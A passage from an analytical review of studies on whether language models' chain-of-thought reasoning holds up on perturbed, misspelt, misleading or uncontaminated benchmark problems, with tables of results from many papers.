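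This alone could account for much of CoT's lost advantage. Suppose that swapped letters made 22% of the problems unsolvable, enough to lower CoT from 90% to 70%. Direct prompting would fall by the same proportion, from 42% to about 33%. CoT's advantage would then shrink from 48 points to 37, even if reasoning helped as much as before on the remaining problems. The observed advantage of 30 points is within the margin of error of 37.

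Another of their experiments shows that where an error appears matters more than whether there is one. They used GSM-IC, a set that Shi, Chen and colleagues created in 2023 by inserting irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems. Swapping letters in the relevant part of a problem lowered four models' scores by an average of 21.0 points. The same kind of error in an irrelevant sentence of equal length lowered them by 2.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

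#### GPT-5.4 with reasoning on and off

Zhu and colleagues also tested a close matched pair, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high". They used the same four benchmarks, again with 100 questions each:

| GPT-5.4, reasoning off / on | Original | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% / 89% | 77% / 70% | 87% / 86% |
| PIQA | 95% / 91% | 79% / 83% | 88% / 90% |
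| HellaSwag | 83% / 86% | 77% / 63% | 86% / 78% |
| GSM8K | 97% / 96% | 93% / 87% | 82% / 73% |
| *Average* | 90.8% / 90.5% | 81.5% / 75.8% | 85.8% / 81.8% |
| *Advantage of reasoning* | −0.3 points | −5.8 points | −4.0 points |

Reasoning made no difference on the original questions and seemed to hurt on the misspelt ones. The researchers conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage from typos, perhaps by carrying an early misreading through more steps. Changed digits probably don't explain the result for wrong-key typos, because reasoning also hurt on the three benchmarks other than GSM8K. Both settings averaged 88.7% on those benchmarks before the typos, then fell to 77.7% with reasoning off and 72.0% with it on.

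But the evidence for that conclusion is limited. With wrong keys, the average drop was 5.5 points larger with reasoning on, and the margin of error is about 7 points if we treat the scores as independent. Much of the difference comes from HellaSwag, and on PIQA the drop was smaller with reasoning on. Reasoning is unlikely to give GPT-5.4 much protection against typing errors, but these results don't establish that it does harm. A rerun that used 1,000 questions per benchmark, as in the tests of the smaller models, and left digits unchanged would do much to settle the question.

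#### Misspelt programming tasks

Tests of code generation also suggest that CoT is fragile when a prompt contains typing errors. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the English descriptions of Python tasks in seven ways. Some changes affected single characters, such as random capitals and swapped letters. Others replaced words with synonyms or translated the description into another language and back. They tested models from three families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, with and without CoT on 210 tasks from one benchmark and 298 from another.

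CoT didn't consistently make the models better or more robust. Its effect depended on the model, the task and the kind of change. It was fairly robust to changes in sentence structure but not to character-level noise.

In one example, irregular capitals led Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to a different plan for scheduling tasks. It sorted the tasks in a queue when given the original description, but simulated a clock when given the altered one. Neither program looks correct as printed. The first ignores the tasks' start times, and the second would run forever because it never removes a finished task. The example shows that a trivial change to the prompt can redirect a chain of thought, but not that it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

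### Misleading code

Code allows a cleaner test because researchers can run an altered program to check that its output hasn't changed. Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeCrash*, did this with 1,279 questions, most of which ask a model to predict what a short Python program will return. They altered the programs in four main ways:

- **Structure:** they renamed variables, rewrote conditions in a roundabout form and added code that never runs.
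- **Comments:** they added obviously false descriptions of individual lines.
- **Print statements:** they put the same kind of false description into commands that display text.
- **Hints:** they added a plausible but wrong comment about the result, written by GPT-4o.

A comment doesn't affect what a program does, so these questions avoid the ambiguity of a maths problem that mentions five small kiwis. The direct prompt included two solved examples and the CoT prompt included one, so the comparison is close to fair.

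Across 17 standard models, the average relative drop was 23.2% with direct prompting and 13.8% with CoT. An earlier version of the paper, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has almost the same averages and breaks them down by type of change:

| Change | Average relative drop, direct | Average relative drop, CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Misleading comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
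| Misleading print statements | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| Misleading hints | 19.7% | 6.2% |
| *Weighted average* | 23.2% | 13.7% |

The weighted average counts structure as half, hints as a quarter, and comments and print statements as an eighth each. Converted into accuracy, this average is a fall from 57.5% to 44.3% for direct prompting and from 77.6% to 67.4% for CoT. CoT's overall advantage grew from 20 points to 23. It grew for 12 of the 17 models, with the largest increase for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 24 points to 38. It shrank most for Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 23 points to 17.

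CoT probably helped because it led the models to trace what each line does, which exposes false hints. It helped least with misleading print statements. These lines run, so a model tracing the program has to process them, and Lam and colleagues found that models often worked the false messages into their reasoning. With print statements, Gemini 1.5 Flash's relative drop was larger under CoT (42%) than under direct prompting (32%).

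Telling models to ignore comments also worked better when they reasoned. On 479 questions based on real coding problems, misleading comments lowered DeepSeek-V3's CoT score from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction raised it to 82.1%. With direct prompting, the instruction raised the score only from 39.7% to 41.8%. A model that answers at once may be unable to ignore the comments even when told to.

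CoT was also less affected when the researchers reversed the task and asked for an input that would produce a given output. Structural changes lowered scores by 27% with direct prompting and 20% with CoT. Misleading comments hardly mattered, and sometimes raised scores with direct prompting, because many different inputs can be correct and the false comments sometimes pointed models to an easy one.

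#### Reasoning-trained models

DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the altered programs than DeepSeek-V3, its standard counterpart, even when V3 used CoT. These scores combine both sets of questions, with V3's altered scores calculated from its relative drops:

| | Original | Structure | Comments | Print statements | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 67.8% | 53.3% | 50.3% | 54.9% | 55.7% |
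| DeepSeek-V3, CoT | 89.5% | 80.6% | 73.6% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 93.9% | 96.6% | 95.4% |
| *CoT's advantage in V3* | +21.7 | +27.3 | +23.3 | +17.8 | +30.7 |
| *R1's advantage over V3 with CoT* | +7.5 | +15.2 | +20.3 | +23.9 | +9.0 |

R1's lead over V3 with CoT grew under every change. R1 was already near 100% accuracy on the original programs, so some of that growth could be a ceiling effect, as it may have been on MATH-Perturb. But on MATH-Perturb the reasoning-trained model's percentage reduction in errors stayed about the same, whereas here it mostly increased. R1 made 72% fewer errors than V3 with CoT on the original programs, 77% to 88% fewer after changes to structure, comments or print statements, and 66% fewer with hints. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning training can protect a model against a disruption, although R1 and V3 also differ in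 the rest of their later training.

OpenAI's o3-mini had no such protection against misleading hints. On the questions based on real coding problems, it fell from first place to last:

| Model | Original | Misleading hints | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1,084 → 3,767 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 79.3% | 240 → 330 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 906 → 2,597 |
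| QwQ-32B (reasoning-trained) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 1,518 → 3,713 |
| GPT-4o, CoT | 94.4% | 94.8% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V3, CoT | 92.1% | 90.0% | not reported |

More reasoning made o3-mini more vulnerable to the hints. High effort beat low effort by 1 point on the original programs but trailed it by almost 8 with the hints. The 20,000-token cap can't fully explain high effort's 28-point drop in accuracy with the hints. The high-effort responses averaged 3,767 tokens, so at most 19% of them could have reached the cap. Perhaps o3-mini treats a confident comment as information from the user and reasons towards it. But with misleading comments, low effort lost 12 points on the same questions and high effort lost fewer than 6. Whether extra reasoning helps o3-mini therefore depends on how believable the false information is.

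#### The cost of contradictions

Even when reasoning-trained models did not follow a hint, they used far more tokens. DeepSeek-R1's average nearly tripled and QwQ-32B's more than doubled. A comparison of accuracy alone would miss this increase, which would lower accuracy under a tight token limit.

In 4 of the 479 tasks, a misleading hint sent QwQ-32B into a loop that ran past 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues analysed one of these responses in detail. The model first worked out the correct output, then identified the conflict with the hint and began to check its work. It repeatedly traced the program, tried possibilities by brute force and generated explanations for the conflict. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" became more frequent as the response went on, and it ended with the model writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

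The loops were so rare that they did little damage to QwQ-32B's score, which fell only 1 point on these questions. They matter more to users who pay by the token or need a quick answer.

The same changes also lower scores on newer problems. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied them to programs from two coding websites and tested 26 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Performance fell by an average of 14.1%. That average combines standard and reasoning-trained models, so it doesn't show how the gap between them changed.

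### Worked examples

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of examples in the prompt but gives little evidence on whether examples help or hurt on disrupted questions. It compares base models with instruction-tuned versions, trained to follow requests, and counts a question as solved if any of 20 responses is right.

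| GSM8K, CoT prompts | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, instruction-tuned | 67.6% | 95.8% |
| Kimi-K2, base | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Llama3-70B, instruction-tuned | 58.2% | 91.5% |
| Llama3-70B, base | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 86.5% | 83.3% |

Munjal and colleagues infer that instruction-tuned models depend on examples instead of reasoning for themselves, but their sampling methods effectively gave the base models many more chances. For base models, they started each of the 20 responses with a different token, which produces a wide variety of attempts. For instruction-tuned models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which is so low that the 20 responses would be nearly identical.

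The zero-shot scores also seem to reflect a formatting problem. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B beat Kimi-K2 by 17 points, although Kimi-K2 has more than a thousand times as many weights. Instruction-tuned models had to put their answers in a structured data format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from ordinary text. The examples may have helped the larger models mainly with the format, as they did for Qwen2.5 in Pushkin and colleagues' tests.

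The study's only disrupted questions were the hard versions from MATH-Perturb, and the results cover four instruction-tuned models and no base models. The models' scores depended heavily on the grading program. Qwen3-14B fell from 78.0% on MATH-500 to 39.8% on the hard versions with one program, and from 84.4% to 68.1% with another. MATH-500 is an easier baseline than the problems that Huang and colleagues altered, so neither drop isolates the effect of the changes.

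The study also includes MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, where base models beat six of the eight instruction-tuned models when the prompt had no examples. MedCalc changes the subject but keeps the usual form of the questions, so it doesn't test disruption. Some of the scores may also be copying errors, because the base versions of two unrelated models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama3-3B, have exactly the same score in six of the seven categories.

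The Blocksworld test with renamed actions is more direct for reasoning-trained models. A solved example lowered o1-preview's score, even though it used the same misleading names as the problem and so should have been relevant. The disruption may not have caused this drop, because examples also tend to lower reasoning-trained models' scores on intact benchmarks.

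## Training experiments and problems no model has seen

Most disrupted benchmarks test models whose training data is secret, so researchers have to guess how familiar the original questions were. Some researchers avoid this by training a model themselves and choosing all of its training data. Others test existing models on problems created after training ended.

### Models trained only on letter puzzles

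Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters. The main experiments use two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end of the string. Each prompt contains a string and the names of two operations, and the model learns to write the intermediate string before the answer.

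| Prompt | Step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| APPL, F1 then F2 | NCCY | CCYN |
| APPL, F2 then F1 | PPLA | CCYN |
| APPL, F1 then F1 | NCCY | APPL |
| APPL, F2 then F2 | PPLA | PLAP |

The models had been trained on nothing else, so the researchers knew exactly how each test differed from the training data. A response counted as an exact match only if both the step and the answer were right.

| Training data | Test | Exact match |
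|---|---|---|
| The same pairs of operations as in the test | Familiar pairs | 100% |
| Three of the four pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| F1 then F1 only | F1 then F2 | 0% |
| F1 then F1 only | F2 then F2 | 0% |
| Four-letter strings only | Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters | 0% |

When "F1 then F1" was the missing pair, the models always wrote the correct step, NCCY, but then almost always gave a wrong answer. They seemed to finish the problem as if it were "F1 then F2". The rare correct answers were coincidences, on strings such as ANAN that both operations turn into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006%) have this property, which is enough to explain the 0.01% accuracy.

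Models trained only on "F1 then F2" made the opposite error on "F2 then F1". Their steps were all wrong, but their answers were all right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the final string. When the researchers introduced an operation that reverses the string, so that order did matter, the answers were all wrong too.

On strings of a new length, the models added or dropped letters to match the length they were trained on. They did better if their training text mixed lengths. Models trained only on one-operation problems also failed on two-operation problems, and vice versa.

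Zhao and colleagues conclude that CoT reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a mathematical bound:

Test error ≤ training error + 2B × D + B × √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

B is the largest possible error on one example, D measures how much the test data differs from the training data (0 for identical, 1 for no overlap), n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The bound is only an upper limit, so the error may grow with D but doesn't have to. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound is at least B, which no error can exceed. The bound also applies to any model, whether or not it writes out steps.

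Some of the zeros were unavoidable. A model trained only on F1 has never seen the label F2, and the prompt doesn't define it, so a person would fail too. Deleting a letter from the string, one of the study's "format" changes, also changes the correct answer. The missing-pair test is fairer, but three pairs are few enough that a model could learn each as a separate procedure. A model trained on hundreds of pairs would be more likely to learn each operation on its own.

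The failures were also easy to repair. The models quickly learned the new kind of problem through further training in which it made up about 15 of every 100,000 examples. Because every model wrote steps, the experiments don't test whether writing steps kept an advantage over answering directly.

### Do large models fail in the same way?

An obvious objection is that a small model trained on letter strings has never read an instruction or a definition. A large model has, and can use a rule that the prompt explains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their letter puzzles may not capture the complexity of natural language. Their reply is that size made little difference. Models with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights failed in similar ways, and so did two larger models that they fine-tuned on the puzzles:

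| Exact match after fine-tuning | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairs | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of known operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One new operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.3% |

This only partly answers the objection. Narrow training evidently produces a narrow skill in larger models too. Both models could carry out the first of two operations, since they wrote its result as their intermediate step, but they scored 0% on problems with only one operation. They had probably learned to produce a two-operation response regardless of the prompt.

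But fine-tuning on one rigid format is much narrower than the training behind a commercial model. In McCoy and colleagues' letter-shifting tests, o1-preview still decoded 47% of the least probable messages. That is too low to count as reliable rule-following, but much better than the near-total failure in the letter puzzles.

### Models that memorise and learn

Fine-tuning on a more varied task gave a less bleak result. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights", Ann must be a knight and Bob a knave. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knight", Ann must be a knave and Bob a knight.

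A program can generate huge numbers of these puzzles, make small changes like this one and calculate the new solution. The researchers used it to measure memorisation:

Memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.90 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.30.

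In one study, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned on puzzles with two to eight people, usually 1,000 for each number of people. Some training sets included the reasoning steps and others only the answers. The memorisation score, which is the share of puzzles a model solved in their original form but not after a small change, reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. Changing a puzzle's logic hurt performance more than changing its wording.

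The same training made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers only, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen ones, up from almost none. Models trained on puzzles with a given number of people also tended to improve on puzzles with more or fewer people.

Memorisation and generalisation can rise together because the memorisation score depends on accuracy as well as consistency. Suppose accuracy on the training puzzles rises from 40% to 100%, while the share of solved puzzles that the model gets wrong after they are changed falls from 80% to 50%. The memorisation score rises from 0.32 to 0.50, although the model has become more consistent. Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in Llama3-8B as training went on.

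The score also includes ordinary mistakes, because a model that usually reasons correctly will sometimes solve a puzzle and then fail the altered version by accident. Puzzles outside the training set provide a check, since the model can't have memorised them. The score was higher on training puzzles, so the model did memorise, but the difference between the two scores measures memorisation better than the training score alone.

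Llama3-8B improved on unseen puzzles even when every answer in its training data misidentified at least one person. The researchers suggest that it learned from the correct parts of those answers, though it may also have learned how to format an answer. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve under the same conditions, but it did when no more than half of the training answers were wrong.

These findings suggest that a model that solves a familiar problem but fails a slightly altered one may have memorised the first and still have learned something general about problems of that type. This weakens the common inference that failure on a disrupted benchmark shows only memorisation.

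The study also compares models on new puzzles without fine-tuning. OpenAI's reasoning-trained o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles, while no other tested model solved more than 11%. CoT prompts didn't fundamentally change the other models' results on the hard puzzles. The models aren't matched pairs, but memorised answers can't explain a 75-point lead on newly generated puzzles.

### Reinforcement learning and leaked tests

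If a benchmark leaks into a model's training data, reinforcement learning might raise the model's score just by making it better at recalling answers. Researchers began to suspect this when Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics benchmarks even after training with random or incorrect rewards, while the same training did little for Llama models.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for leaks by showing models the first 60% of each problem and asking them to continue. The table gives the share of problems each model completed word for word.

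| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's score fell to 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5, so the model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems before.

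The researchers then built a test that couldn't have leaked. A program generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, using whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on 700 expressions at a time and tested it on 300 others. Many answers had long decimals, so the reward depended on how close the model's answer a was to the true answer b:

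Reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards did not reliably improve its performance, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it.

Random rewards can help on leaked problems because the training method limits how far an update can change a token's probability, here to within 20% of its old value. If a token already has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above 1 and so has no effect. The lower limit still applies, so random updates raise the token's probability on balance. At a probability of 0.5, both limits apply and the random updates roughly cancel out. A memorised answer consists mostly of high-probability tokens, so training on random rewards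 can strengthen it.

Formatting also explained part of the MATH-500 gain. The base model scored much lower when its prompt used Qwen's official chat format, and much of the apparent improvement only restored the score it had without that format.

Wu and colleagues show that a score increase on a leaked benchmark is poor evidence of better reasoning. Their own clean test suggests that not all gains from reinforcement learning are recall, but it covers only one narrow skill, and its training and test problems come from the same generator. The leak was in the base model's training data, so it inflated scores before reinforcement learning began. That fits the VAR-MATH results, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost a larger share of its accuracy on renumbered competition problems than the models trained from it did.

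Newer models have the same problem. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used a method that flags a test item as memorised if the model assigns it a lower probability after being shown other items from the same benchmark. The method flagged 45.9% of MATH items for Qwen3-4B and 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B. It also flagged 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates the benchmark, which is a rough indication of the false-alarm rate. The high figure for Llama suggests that leaks aren't confined to Qwen, even though an earlier Llama model could recite few of the problems.

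### Competitions held after training

New competitions provide problems that a model can't have memorised and that are hard enough for reasoning to matter. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of each event, with four attempts at every problem. The table shows three pairs on two competitions from February 2025, the AIME and the Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT), each with 30 problems.

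| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning-trained) | 70.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| *Advantage* | +45.0 | +28.4 |
| o1 (reasoning-trained) | 81.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| *Advantage* | +70.0 | +42.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning-trained) | 53.3% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| *Advantage* | +25.8 | +22.5 |

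The reasoning-trained models led in all six comparisons by much more than the margin of error on each score, which ranged from 4 to 9 points. They also led on problems without standard methods. Across the two competitions, o1 solved 62% of the combinatorics problems and GPT-4o solved none.

The size of the advantage depends on which standard model is used for comparison, though. An updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 29.2% on HMMT, which cuts DeepSeek-R1's leads to 20.0 and 12.5 points. That version came out in March 2025, after both competitions, so its training data could have included the problems.

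Scores on older competitions are less trustworthy. Balunovic and colleagues compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 competitions, using the results of human contestants to adjust for differences in difficulty. On AIME 2024, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected from this comparison, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning-trained model, scored about 40 points higher. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, which is less well known and probably less common in training data. AIME 2024 is therefore a poor choice for measuring how much reasoning training helps.

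The researchers found that problems similar to 8 of the 30 in the new AIME 2025 competition were already online, compared with one for HMMT. These were mostly easy problems, and they can't account for all of DeepSeek-R1's advantage over DeepSeek-V3. Even if R1 had solved all eight from memory and V3 had solved none, R1 would still lead by about 59% to 34% on the other 22.

A new AIME problem has a new answer, but it is still a short, carefully worded question of a type that models have trained on thousands of times. *MathArena* therefore shows that reasoning-trained models keep their advantage when they can't have memorised the answers, but it doesn't test whether they keep it when the benchmark's pattern is disrupted.

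Competitions with numerical answers are also becoming too easy to separate the best models. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025. The researchers later stopped adding standard models because those models consistently did worse.

### Unpublished physics problems

Research problems are harder and less uniform. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers tested five AI agents (models that can run programs and use other tools) on each problem, with and without web search.

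| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the problems, for less than $3 each on average. At first it seemed to have made several more errors, but the experts checked these cases and found mistakes in their own solutions.

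Many contributors created a problem by changing a calculation in one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. One problem concerns a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, while the original paper worked in five dimensions. When given web search, the agents using Gemini and GLM reused the five-dimensional formulas without the necessary changes, while those using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 adapted them correctly. The problem resembles the hard changes in MATH-Perturb, where a remembered method fails unless the model modifies it.

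On another problem, even a strong agent, Claude Opus 5.5, used the initial data from a relevant paper it had found instead of the different data in the prompt. It didn't make this mistake when it had no web search.

The models usually did about as well without web search, although many of the problems depend on specialised formulas. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. The models therefore used both memory and reasoning, recalling a method and then working out a new result. Physicists do the same, although they would normally need to look up more formulas.

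All five agents ran at their model's highest reasoning setting, so the results can't show how much reasoning contributed. Each agent also attempted the full set only once per condition. With 50 problems, 49 correct answers are consistent with a true success rate from about 90% to nearly 100%.

### Open problems and changes of wording

An unsolved problem has no answer for a model to memorise. Chandra and colleagues list several that AI agents solved in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's Claude model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets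 a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These successes refute the strongest version of the pattern-matching argument, which is that models can only reproduce solutions from their training data. Models could still sometimes apply a familiar solution where it doesn't fit, as a weaker version of the argument claims.

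A system searching for a proof needs only one correct attempt if a proof checker can reject the failures. If 1% of its attempts are correct, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), though a single attempt would almost always fail. To be robust to small changes, a model must instead be right on nearly every version of a problem, usually without a checker.

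These problems are also unusually well worded. A theorem in Lean has an exact formal statement, competition organisers vet their questions, and the physics researchers refined theirs with experts. The tests don't repeat the same problems with typing errors or irrelevant details added, so they can't show how often such changes would turn a right answer into a wrong one. In Zhu and colleagues' small test, typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy even with reasoning on.

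A better test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could take problems from a new competition, write an altered version of each before anyone publishes the solutions, and run the same model on both versions with reasoning on and off. Khouja and colleagues came close with respelled olympiad problems from 2025, but they had only five problems.
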